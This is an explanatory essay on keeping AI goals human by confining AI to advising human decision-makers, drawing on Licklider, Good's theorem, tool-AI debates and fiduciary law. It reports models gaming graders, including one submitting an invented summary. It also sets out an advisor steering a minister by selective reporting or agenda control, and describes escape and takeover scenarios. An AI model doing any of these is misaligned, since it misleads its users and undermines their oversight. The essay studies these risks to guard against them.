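# AI advisors with human decision-makers as a way to keep an AI system's goals human

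## Advisors, decision-makers and the problem of giving an AI goals

An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a person information or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. The person who hears the advice and chooses is the decision-maker (other writers say principal, user or judge). One proposal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm, is to use the most capable systems only as advisors. A machine that acts by itself needs goals that somebody has to write, whereas an advisor can leave the goals to a person who already has them and never had to spell them out. The pair means the advisor and the decision-maker considered together as one system that makes choices.

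### Why a goal is hard to write down

Early programmers mostly avoided the problem because they gave computers steps to follow. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) observed that people, unlike computers, are usually given goals instead of steps. For example, someone travelling from Boston to Los Angeles rarely sets out with a detailed description of the route, but knows the destination and corrects course along the way. Licklider hoped computers would come to accept goals too.

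Developers of modern AI systems rarely write out the steps a system should follow. Instead, they choose a measure of success, usually called the reward, and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well. Anything they leave out of the measure has no effect on that process.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gives the example of an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsalable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier. He wanted bottles he could sell, but this was so obvious to him that he did not think to write it down. If he added a rule that the factory must sell what it makes, it might sell everything below cost.

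Human values are much harder to specify than a goal about bottles. People disagree about them, weigh them differently from one situation to the next, and notice some of them only when someone violates them. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the ways a written goal can miss the intended one into three types, illustrated with road traffic. A city may give the right things the wrong weights, such as too little weight to carbon emissions relative to travel time. It may use a proxy for its real concern, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Or it may measure traffic only on certain roads, such as highways, and push congestion onto local streets.

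The three researchers then built nine faulty rewards of these kinds in four simulated settings and trained systems of different sizes on them. As the systems became more capable, the outcome the researchers actually wanted got worse in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it got worse abruptly. One setting simulated an epidemic using data from Austin, Texas. Each day the system received test results, but not the true number of infections, and could tighten, loosen or keep the distancing rules on a five-stage scale. The faulty reward counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. The larger system learned to impose restrictions early, before hospitals showed visible signs of trouble. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so it scored very well on the faulty reward. But it also confined people who could see no reason for it, which Pan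 and colleagues point out may cause unrest.

The experiment's "true" standard was itself a formula that the researchers wrote, with political cost as one more term, so the result concerns only what happens when a term is left out. It doesn't help identify which terms to include. Four of the nine faulty rewards did no damage, but the sudden changes came with little warning, so it would be hard to know beforehand whether a wrong goal would be harmless.

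Current language models train on enormous amounts of human writing and can often work out what a person meant, which Wiener's factory arguably could not, but they don't always act on it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that systems exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. The same systems showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed cheating when the testers asked.

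In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked for the same behaviour in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every leading model they tested did this at least some of the time in most of the settings, meeting the letter of its task but not the intent. In one setting, the model's tasks included summarising an article, but the file for that task was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading code, which checked little beyond the format, and submitted an invented summary in the correct format. The models date mostly from 2025, and their rates varied widely, with Grok 4 highest and the Claude models lowest. Explicit instructions not to exploit particular features of the setting reduced the behaviour substantially but did not eliminate it.

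Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves want. This is difficult because it requires both stating what they want and getting the system to pursue that instead of the nearest measurable substitute. Human-compatible goals are goals that leave people well off by their own standards when a very capable system pursues them. A system can be aligned without having human-compatible goals. For example, a system that faithfully served a tyrant would count as aligned with him but could leave other people badly off.

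### Agents and superintelligence

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal. A chatbot that drafts a letter demanding a refund is at most a borderline case. If the same model has access to the customer's email account and is instructed to get the money back, it is an agent.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a superintelligent system as one that is far better than any human expert at essentially every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. This excludes tasks like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can be far better than a careful adult. He worries about superintelligent agents in particular. Many goals are easier to reach with more power, so such agents may have incentives to resist correction, mislead their designers or acquire resources without permission. If enough of them did so and people failed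 to stop them, AI systems would become the dominant actors on the planet.

Carlsmith distinguishes several ways of escaping that outcome. People solve the alignment problem, in his sense, if they build superintelligent agents and can safely get the main benefits from them. They avoid it if they never build such agents, perhaps getting the benefits from AI that is not an agent or from humans with enhanced minds. They handle it if they build the agents but can safely use them only for limited tasks or under tight restrictions. The advisor proposal seems to be a way of avoiding the problem, but it would be a way of handling it if a superintelligent advisor turned out to be an agent that people had confined to giving advice. Much of the literature on oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) and tool AI (systems that compute and display options for a person without acting on them) is about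 which of these descriptions is correct.

### A health minister in an epidemic

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading through a country. The health minister has an AI system that receives test results, hospital admissions and school attendance figures, and forecasts epidemics better than anyone on her staff. She could use it in at least three ways.

The minister could let the system act alone. The ministry gives it a goal, such as keeping deaths and economic losses low, and connects it to the government's computers. It closes the schools in one district on Tuesday and reopens them on Friday, and in between it moves ventilators across the country and orders vaccine. The minister can read about these actions in a log. Anything she cares about has to be in the goal already, or the system has to infer it correctly.

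She could let the system do the same planning and draft the same orders, but carry out each order only after she signs it. This puts a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it.

Or she could use the system only for advice. She asks how keeping the schools open for two more weeks would affect hospital admissions, and which regions will run out of beds first. The system answers, and it may recommend closing the schools on Monday, but it can't close them itself. If she agrees, her officials write the order and carry it out. If she remembers a promise she made to parents in the spring, or suspects that one region will ignore the order, she can take that into account without ever having described it to a machine. Both this and the approval arrangement keep a human in the loop, but they differ in who draws up the decision and who carries it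 out.

The same model could serve in all three roles. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. They argue that this is a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They distinguish both from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which developers can restrict by giving the system fewer tools. In those terms, requiring the minister's signature lowers the system's autonomy but leaves its tools in place, while confining it to advice also takes the tools away.

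*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The minister who reads the log is an observer, and the one who only takes advice is closest to an operator, although even an operator's agent may carry out an action when told to.

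The middle arrangement fits the scale less well than its name suggests. According to the summary in the TrustX framework, an agent at the approver level turns to the user only in specified risk scenarios, so most of its actions would go ahead without her. That is weaker than having a human in the loop as defined above. Schemes also differ on who the "consultant" is. In one by Morris and colleagues, included in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, the consultant is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas on the scale of Feng and colleagues the consultant is the human and the agent leads the work.

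### From symbiosis to intelligence amplification

The idea of keeping a person in charge of a thinking machine is about as old as computers. Licklider came to it partly by recording his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting other people's measurements into comparable form and plotting graphs. Once he had plotted a graph, the answer was often obvious in seconds. He proposed giving this clerical work to the computer. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer would test models, answer questions and make elementary evaluations of suggested courses of action.

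Licklider did not expect the arrangement to last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions eventually, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". Before then he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and machines would work together. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do much militarily significant thinking alone by 1980, which left about fifteen years to use the partnership once somebody had built it, though Licklider added that it might be ten years or five hundred. He also noted that some decision-makers have more time than others. A company president can wait for briefings and conferences, whereas a military commander should not count on more than ten minutes for a critical decision. A health minister probably falls between them, with days for some choices and hours for others.

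Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described the partnership from the user's point of view. An architect works at a screen about three feet wide, with a computer he calls his "clerk". All the design proposals come from the architect, who sketches an excavation into a hillside, adds walls and shifts the whole structure by five feet. When he checks whether the windows will dazzle drivers, the clerk calculates that one of them will throw strong reflections onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

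Engelbart adopted the term intelligence amplification for this, crediting it to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The term now covers any use of technology to raise a person's own ability to think and decide. In Engelbart's account, the architect's native intelligence stays the same, and the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person with his tools, language and methods. This is an earlier description of the pair formed by a human decision-maker and an AI advisor, and it also includes the person's working habits.

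In both accounts the person is better than the machine at the substance of the work. Wiener, writing two months after Licklider, considered the case where the machine is better. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated the actions of less intelligent Roman masters.

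In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and described two routes to it. One was autonomous AI, and the other was amplifying human intelligence through networks, better interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He thought amplification was probably easier, since the hardest development problems were already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He found existing decision-support products too "oracular" and suggested developing software in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. He also suggested chess tournaments open to human-computer teams.

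Vinge also described the kind of advisor that AI safety researchers now worry about. He imagined a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given enough years of his own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" whose side effect would be to free him. Vinge had hoped that amplifying humans would be clearly safer than building such a mind, but by the end of the essay he was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. Amplified individuals could form a sinister elite, and humans have an evolutionary history of deadly competition that a newly built mind might lack.

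For Licklider and Engelbart, a machine that could outthink its user was still some way off. In late 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. A minister who consults one about an epidemic may already be unable to check much of its reasoning herself.

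## The argument for leaving decisions to a human

If the health minister uses an AI system only for advice, her own goals should govern the result, however capable the system becomes. That argument rests on five premises:

1. The human makes the choices, so the pair pursues the human's goals, and other people can accept those goals.
2. The advisor has no aim of its own that steers its advice.
3. The human can tell good advice from harmful advice.
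4. The human's values and judgement survive a long course of advice.
5. The pair performs well enough that nobody removes the human or reduces her role to a formality.

If all five are true, a very capable advisor is roughly as safe as the person who uses it. The second and third can partly make up for each other. A minister who can spot bad advice will suffer little harm from an advisor's hidden aim, and one who can't will still do fine if the advisor has no such aim. Nothing can replace the first, because even a perfect advisor would leave the minister's goals as they were, good or bad.

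### What information can do for a rational chooser

The formal core of the argument comes from decision theory, which describes a chooser by her utility function and her beliefs. Her utility function, *u*, gives each outcome a number according to how much she values it. Her beliefs, *p*, give each outcome a probability for each act she might choose. The expected utility of an act is the average of *u* over its possible outcomes, weighted by *p*, and a rational chooser picks the act with the highest expected utility. An advisor changes *p* but not *u*, so the minister understands the epidemic better but has the same view of what would count as a good way out of it.

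This is reassuring only if better information doesn't lead her to worse choices. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational chooser should never expect free information to make her choices worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Suppose the minister must choose one of two treatments for all severe cases. The virus could be either of two strains, which she thinks equally likely. Her utility is the number of patients who survive out of every 100:

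| | Strain X | Strain Y |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 60 | 60 |
| New treatment | 90 | 20 |

Without advice, she expects the new treatment to save 55 (half of 90 plus half of 20), so she chooses the standard one and saves 60. If an advisor could tell her the strain for certain, she would use the new treatment against strain X and the standard one against strain Y, and save 75 on average.

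Suppose the advisor identifies the strain correctly only 80 per cent of the time. When it reports X, the probability of X rises to 80 per cent and the new treatment saves 76 on average. When it reports Y, she sticks with the standard treatment and saves 60. Each report is equally likely, so she can expect to save 68. If the advisor guessed at random, she would still save 60, the same as without it.

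The general result, where *e* stands for a possible report and *a* for an act, is

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a E[u(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\max_a E[u(a)]$$

The left side is what she expects if she hears the report and then chooses, and the right side is what she expects if she chooses now. The left can't be smaller, because she can always ignore the report and do what she would have done anyway. Good's result is about what she should expect before she hears the report, so she can still be unlucky. If the strain is Y and the advisor wrongly reports X, only 20 patients survive instead of 60.

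The proof assumes that the minister learns the report for certain and revises her probabilities by the standard rule, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence. Other assumptions are harder to drop, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the unqualified conclusion as clearly false. For example, the proof also assumes that asking does not itself change the outcome. If news that she has requested a forecast sends thousands of worried people to hospital, she may do better not to ask.

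The theorem also doesn't protect a chooser who is wrong about how her advisor selects what to report. Suppose the advisor has results from ten small trials, each of which points to the right strain 80 per cent of the time. It wants the minister to adopt the new treatment, so it reports only one result, choosing a favourable one if it can. She thinks there was only one trial. If the strain is X, the advisor almost always has a favourable result to show her. If the strain is Y, it still has one 89 per cent of the time. She believes what she hears, chooses the new treatment far too often, and saves about 57 patients in 100, three fewer than with no advisor, even though every report she received was true. She would have done very slightly better than with no advice if the advisor had six trials to pick from, and slightly worse if it had seven.

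If she knew how the advisor picked its reports, a favourable one would raise her probability of strain X only from 50 to about 53 per cent. That is too little to justify the new treatment, so she would stay with the standard one and save 60. The advice would be useless but harmless, as Good's theorem implies. She is safe if the advisor has no reason to report selectively (the second premise), which depends partly on how its incentives are designed, or if she can allow for the selection (the third premise).

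### A model of advice for imperfect people

Good's chooser knows what she wants and never reasons badly. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) consider someone who can't fully state her goals and has biases she isn't aware of. The advisor has never seen her work on this problem before, so it has to infer her goals and biases while helping her.

At each step, the advisor suggests an action. In their model, the user first picks the best action she can think of, with some randomness. She then compares it with the suggestion and switches with probability

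$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q'-Q)}}$$

where *Q′* is how good the suggestion looks to her, *Q* is how good her own idea looks, and *β* is how reliably she picks whichever looks better. With *β* = 1, she accepts a suggestion that looks two points better 88 per cent of the time, and one that looks two points worse 12 per cent of the time.

The user's response is evidence about her tastes and biases. If she is planning a day out and turns down a museum across town, she may dislike museums, or she may be reluctant to change a plan she has already started. The advisor keeps a probability for each combination of tastes and biases and updates it after every response. It also looks ahead, so it may make a suggestion partly because users with different tastes or biases would react to it differently.

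De Peuter and Kaski tested this on simulated users. In the first task, the users planned a day trip from a list of 100 attractions. About half the users had an "anchoring" bias and refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from the current route. From 18 interactions onward, users with an advisor planned significantly better trips than users who worked alone or whose assistant learned their tastes and then made the changes itself.

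In the second task, users managed stocks of three products over 50 periods and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. Unassisted users scored 123.7 on average, and users who received advice scored 185.5. The best method that learned the user's goals and then took over scored 165.6. A machine that knew the user's true goals and made all the decisions scored 187.6, so users with advice came very close to the best result available.

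De Peuter and Kaski think advice did well mainly because users ignored the bad suggestions, whereas a machine that acts directly carries out its mistakes. This supports leaving the choice with the person, but the simulated users followed the same general model that the advisor used to understand them. Real people won't match the model as well, and the researchers did not test what happens when it is wrong. They also point out that some biases would lead a user to accept bad advice, and that an advisor with an accurate model of a user's biases could exploit them to weaken the user's control.

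Advice also takes up the user's time. In the stock task, if the user could spare only a few interactions, the best method was to let the machine act on its initial guesses without consulting her.

In De Peuter and Kaski's model, nobody has to give the advisor a finished goal, but somebody has to specify the range of goals it considers, which they concede may be difficult. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that one cannot always infer both a person's goals and her biases from her behaviour. An advisor still has an advantage over a machine that acts on its own, because when it guesses her goals wrong, she usually just rejects its suggestion.

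De Peuter and Kaski offer advice as a promising solution to the alignment problem, citing Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, who define misalignment as the expected difference between the utility function a system pursues and the one its designer has. After putting both functions on a common scale, they prove that

$$\text{true value}\;\ge\;\text{intelligence}-\text{misalignment}$$

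True value is how well things go by the designer's standards, and intelligence is how well they go by the system's own standards. A weak system with a bad goal can still be useful because it makes little progress toward that goal. For highly intelligent systems, Everitt and Hutter expect true value to fall rapidly as misalignment grows. When the system is only an advisor, a person can keep a mistaken goal from leading to action by refusing the advice.

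However, the power to refuse doesn't protect against every failure. Everitt and Hutter also study systems that learn what to pursue from human feedback, and note that once such a system controls the feedback channel, the human is effectively out of the loop. A minister who learns about the epidemic only from her advisor is in a similar position, because she can refuse any recommendation but must judge it by what the advisor tells her.

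### Letting the machine act under uncertainty

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues also start from the fact that people can't write down their goals, but they let the machine act. In an assistance game, the machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are, and treats her behaviour as evidence of them. If she reaches for the off switch, she probably dislikes what the machine is doing, so an uncertain machine has some reason to let her press it. This design relies on the machine's uncertainty to restrain it, whereas the advisor design relies on the person's power to refuse.

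De Peuter and Kaski note that the original version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, assumes the machine already knows the person's biases. They built a variant that infers the biases, acts by default, and can hand a step back to the person when it is unsure. It scored 163.1 on the stock task, well below the score for advice. They argue that a machine acting under uncertainty has to be more cautious than an advisor, because it can't rely on anyone to block its bad decisions. Uncertainty also doesn't always keep the machine from corrupting the data it learns from. Everitt and Hutter cite a constructed environment in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails to prevent this.

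Assistance games do better than AI advisors when the best action is one the person could never understand. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this through imagined memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, the humans may inform the ants but not intervene. They become good at telling the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives.

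In another, the humans act on their best theory of what the ants would want if the ants understood what humans understand, much as the machine in an assistance game would. They set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which decides, amid controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Nobody can ask the ants whether this is right, and Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about what ants would want in such cases.

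People are better placed than ants to take advice because they have language. A minister with no medical training, for example, can follow an explanation of how an infection spreads. If a superintelligent advisor's best ideas can mostly be explained this way, leaving the decision to the minister sacrifices little. Otherwise, she must either pass up the ideas she can't understand or accept them without being able to judge them in any useful sense.

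### Whose goals the pair pursues

Good's theorem holds for any utility function, including a cruel one. Suppose the minister wants as many patients as possible to die. Without advice, she picks the new treatment, and 45 in 100 die. If an advisor does its job perfectly and honestly tells her the strain, she picks the worse treatment each time, and 60 in 100 die.

One reply is that human selfishness is at least familiar. Societies have long experience of restraining bad ministers through courts, elections and colleagues who refuse to cooperate, but much less experience with machines that pursue badly written goals. Those restraints work partly because powerful people need help, however. Someone who wants to rig an election needs people who know how, and some of them will refuse or talk to a journalist. A loyal AI advisor could supply that knowledge instead.

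An AI advisor can't act, so a human decision-maker still needs people to carry out the plan. This is an advantage over giving the decision-maker a force of obedient AI agents, but it disappears once the decision-maker has other machines that can do the work.

A committee is one way to limit the damage a single cruel person can do. It also raises a problem for the formal argument, which assumes one utility function. Everitt and Hutter allow the "human" in their definitions to be a country or an organisation, and still assign it one function. But the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group's preferences may not combine into a single utility function.

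Suppose three ministers are choosing between closing schools, imposing a curfew and shutting the border:

- The first prefers schools to curfew and curfew to border.
- The second prefers curfew to border and border to schools.
- The third prefers border to schools and schools to curfew.

A majority of a committee might prefer closing schools to a curfew, a curfew to shutting the border, and shutting the border to closing schools. If the members vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, whichever option they leave until last will win. An advisor that drafts the agenda could therefore choose the policy without saying anything false. The committee protects the public against one member's cruelty, but it lets the advisor control the outcome in a way that would not work on a single minister with settled preferences.

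A more ambitious idea, which Goldhaber describes in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, is to give every person and every government a trustworthy AI advisor. His main example is an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. If this is dangerous, the advisors will tell their users. Each user will also know that everyone else is hearing much the same thing from an equally good advisor, so a large majority could turn against the race at about the same time.

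Goldhaber lists several reasons for doubt. Advisors may flatter people by confirming what they already believe, and AI companies have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks. In a follow-up, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), he adds that different advisors may tolerate different amounts of risk. Some groups would then hold back while others raced ahead, and even people willing to cooperate if everyone else did would have a reason to defect.

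Giving everyone an equally good advisor would not give them equal power. An education minister can close every school in the country on her advisor's recommendation, while a parent can only keep their own child at home. But the parent could ask a separate advisor whether the minister's published reasons make sense, which would make selfish decisions easier to notice. This is probably the main benefit of giving many people advisors, and it would be smaller if the minister and the parent used the same company's model.

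### Advisors with a fiduciary duty

People who consult a lawyer or a doctor can often rely on the law as well as on that person's character. The law treats many such professionals as fiduciaries, who have discretion over someone else's interests and must put those interests first. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* cites the law professor Nita Farahany, who says that ChatGPT, unlike your doctor, has no fiduciary duty to you.

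Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies running AI assistants already owe their regular users duties of this kind, whatever the terms of service say. An assistant built to give advice presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. The user can't see how the company trained it and has no way to check whose interests it serves. In Lange's view, this creates four duties:

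- Loyalty: the company must not subordinate the user's interests to its own.
- Care: it must find out about harms that users can't see for themselves.
- Good faith: it must revise the system only for purposes consistent with what users reasonably expect from it.
- Candour: it must tell users about important changes.

A company can breach its duty of loyalty without hurting anyone. Lange compares such a company to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from, and who is in breach even if the venture succeeds. A company that trains its assistant to keep users coming back has the same kind of conflict of interest. It must eliminate the conflict if it can, and otherwise prevent the conflict from affecting its judgement. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. Lange thinks protecting its judgement is harder for an AI company than for a financial adviser, because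 a commission is separate from the adviser's advice, while the measure of engagement may be part of what the AI trains on.

This matters for the second premise because an advisor with no aims of its own could still give advice slanted by its developer's aims.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, propose that the US Congress create a duty of loyalty by statute. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the system, avoid steering users towards the companies' own products to the users' detriment, use the data they collect only for users' tasks unless users consent to more, and get users' approval before certain high-stakes actions. They think disclosure alone isn't enough, because users may never see the options the system passed over, such as a cheaper hotel with better reviews than the affiliated one it booked.

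But their duty applies only to a system that acts with delegated authority, so it wouldn't obviously cover the minister's advisor. The same seems true of the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. The bill includes a duty of loyalty to the user, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it is mainly about agents for online shopping and similar activities. Lange's duties would fit an advisor better, since he counts advisor systems among the clearest cases.

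Critics doubt that the legal model fits AI. According to *AI Agents are not ready*, fiduciary duties presuppose judgement and self-protective motives that AI agents lack. The paper also argues that control is split between the company that trains the model, the one that builds the application, and several others. Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid the problem of missing judgement and motives by placing the duty on companies, since software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay damages with. On split control, Lange argues that duties follow control, so companies that share control also share the duties. This is sensible in principle, but a user who received bad advice would still have to find out which company was responsible.

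Legal scholars have proposed similar duties for online platforms, without success. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks thinks the proposals failed because platforms lack the defined purpose, delegation and trust that fiduciary law requires, whereas companies now market AI systems as advisors and therapists.

Even if these proposals worked as intended, an advisor's loyalty to the user would not protect the people her decisions affect. Goldhaber's follow-up compares the ideal advisor to a doctor, who serves the patient's health but has obligations to public health that can take priority. An advisor with similar duties might refuse to help the minister neglect a hostile district. But somebody would have to define those wider duties and build them into the advisor, and the design was appealing because it avoided that step.

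The loss may be tolerable, because a short list of things an advisor won't help with is much easier to write than a full account of human values. Lawyers manage with a similar arrangement, in which they owe their clients loyalty but may not help them commit crimes. But a short list would stop only the abuses that the people who wrote it had thought of, and if they also supplied the advisor to every government, they would hold a good deal of power themselves.

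### The artificial moral advisor

Another approach is to help the decision-maker become a better judge of right and wrong. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) bases its proposal on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. The AI advisor would also be impartial, unemotional and consistent, but it would apply the user's own principles instead of a single moral standard for everyone.

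Suppose the minister believes that age shouldn't affect who gets a ventilator, but has approved a rule that favours patients with the most years left to live. The advisor could point out that the two conflict. She might then drop the rule, or decide that age matters after all. Philosophers call the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, suggest using AI in a related way to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, with donor kidney allocation as their test case.

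One worry is that the minister will simply start doing what the advisor recommends. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that the advisor would respect and even enhance her moral autonomy, because it takes her own principles into account. Their argument is more convincing if the advisor shows her the conflict and leaves her to resolve it than if it gives her an answer, which she could follow without thinking. A moral advisor also doesn't quite fit the simple formal picture, because it may lead her to revise what she values as well as what she believes. It would be hard to tell from outside whether she had given up an old principle on reflection or been talked out of it.

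An AI advisor also wouldn't reliably make a cruel minister kinder. Many cruel policies depend on false beliefs about the victims, or on exceptions that their supporters would never accept for themselves, and the advisor could expose both. But if the minister had her facts right and sincerely believed that people in a hostile district counted for less, an advisor working from her principles would help her apply that belief more consistently.

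## Whether an AI that only gives advice can be free of aims of its own

The second premise is that the advisor has no aim of its own that steers its advice. An advisor has an aim in the relevant sense if it chooses what to tell the minister based on what will happen after she hears it. This doesn't require consciousness or desire. A chess program has an aim in the same sense, because it chooses moves by whether they lead to a win.

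An AI system that only gives advice may or may not have an aim of its own. A reference librarian and a lobbyist may both answer a minister's questions, but only the lobbyist chooses each answer to influence what the minister does next.

### Oracles, tools and agents

The usual definitions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, an oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. The next week's notes, *Superintelligence 16*, cover Bostrom's remaining category, the tool, a system not designed to behave in a goal-directed way.

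An oracle is defined by its outputs, and a tool by how it produces them. A pocket calculator is both. But an oracle can also be an agent whose only possible action is to answer, and a minister who saw only the answers might never notice the difference. *Superintelligence 15* places systems on two scales, goal-directedness and oversight, where oversight is how much continuing say people have in what the system does. Confining an AI to advice gives people oversight. The second premise adds that the system isn't goal-directed, which is much harder to see from outside.

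In practice, one kind of system can often substitute for another. If the minister asks an oracle for step-by-step instructions and her officials follow them, she gets roughly what a genie would have given her. Bostrom therefore treats the categories mainly as different approaches to keeping a system under control.

Some supporters of oracles don't rely on the second premise. One contributor to *Superintelligence 16* grants that an oracle has goals and expects safety to come from limiting its resources, such as giving it too little energy to work out how to trick anyone. This might work for a narrow technical question. But the minister's advisor needs enough computing power to forecast how millions of people will behave in an epidemic, and that is probably enough to forecast how one minister will react to a message.

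### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making superintelligent AI safe. Among other objections, he said it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a discussion he published in July 2011.

Karnofsky (2012) uses Google Maps as his example in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't benefit if the driver accepts the route, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

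He defines both kinds of system as two-step procedures. A tool first calculates which action would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. An agent performs the same calculation and then carries out the action.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a system asked to prevent human suffering. The system might find two plans, killing all humans and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but the user of a tool could look at both and choose to cure diseases.

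Karnofsky also considers the objection that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answers that the tool can treat its existing data as fixed and, if more would help, display a recommendation that people collect it, with its reasons.

He concedes that a tool may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. Some routes to general AI, such as copying and enhancing a human mind, might not allow a tool mode. He admits that he isn't highly confident in the intuition behind his argument, that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

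### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied that most of the difficulty was in the second step. A chess program recommends a move based on a search through an enormous number of positions. Any explanation that a person can read has to leave out nearly all of that search, so the programmers need a rule for what to keep.

One natural rule is to pick the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. To follow it, the program has to model the user and predict how each explanation would change her mind. It would then be searching through ways of influencing her, even though its programmers meant it only to inform her.

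Yudkowsky also doubted that the first step could stay simple. Google Maps can search a road network with standard methods, but no program can score every possible response to an epidemic. To plan better than humans, a program would have to invent shortcuts, do original research and perhaps write new programs, and its advice would depend on all of these as well as on *P*.

He argued that tool AI was not so obviously right that the institute should have discussed it already, but he did not claim it was the wrong design. In the comments on Karnofsky's full essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a commenter defending the institute's view declined to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents. The institute's executive director also accepted that the institute had not answered the argument clearly in writing.

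Karnofsky's argument works well for Google Maps because programmers wrote both the code that finds the route and the code that displays it. He limits his claim to systems in which programmers can separate those two steps. In a modern language model, nobody writes either step, and the same training process shapes both the calculation and the wording. Whether such a system behaves like a tool depends largely on what its developers reward.

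### Three things developers could reward

Suppose a new strain of the virus appears, and the minister asks how likely it is to cause severe illness in children. The advisor's best estimate is 30 per cent. The minister is reluctant to close the schools again, but will probably do so if the danger seems high. Closing them would prevent 1,000 hospital admissions on average, after allowing for the chance that the strain is mild.

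The advisor can send one of three messages:

| Chance of severe illness reported | Expected error | Minister's rating out of 10 | Chance she closes schools | Expected admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.25 | 9 | 5 per cent | 50 |
| 30 per cent | 0.21 | 7 | 20 per cent | 200 |
| 80 per cent | 0.46 | 4 | 90 per cent | 900 |

The error is the squared gap between the reported probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the strain is severe and 0 if it isn't. The honest message has an average error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21, and no other number would give a lower average.

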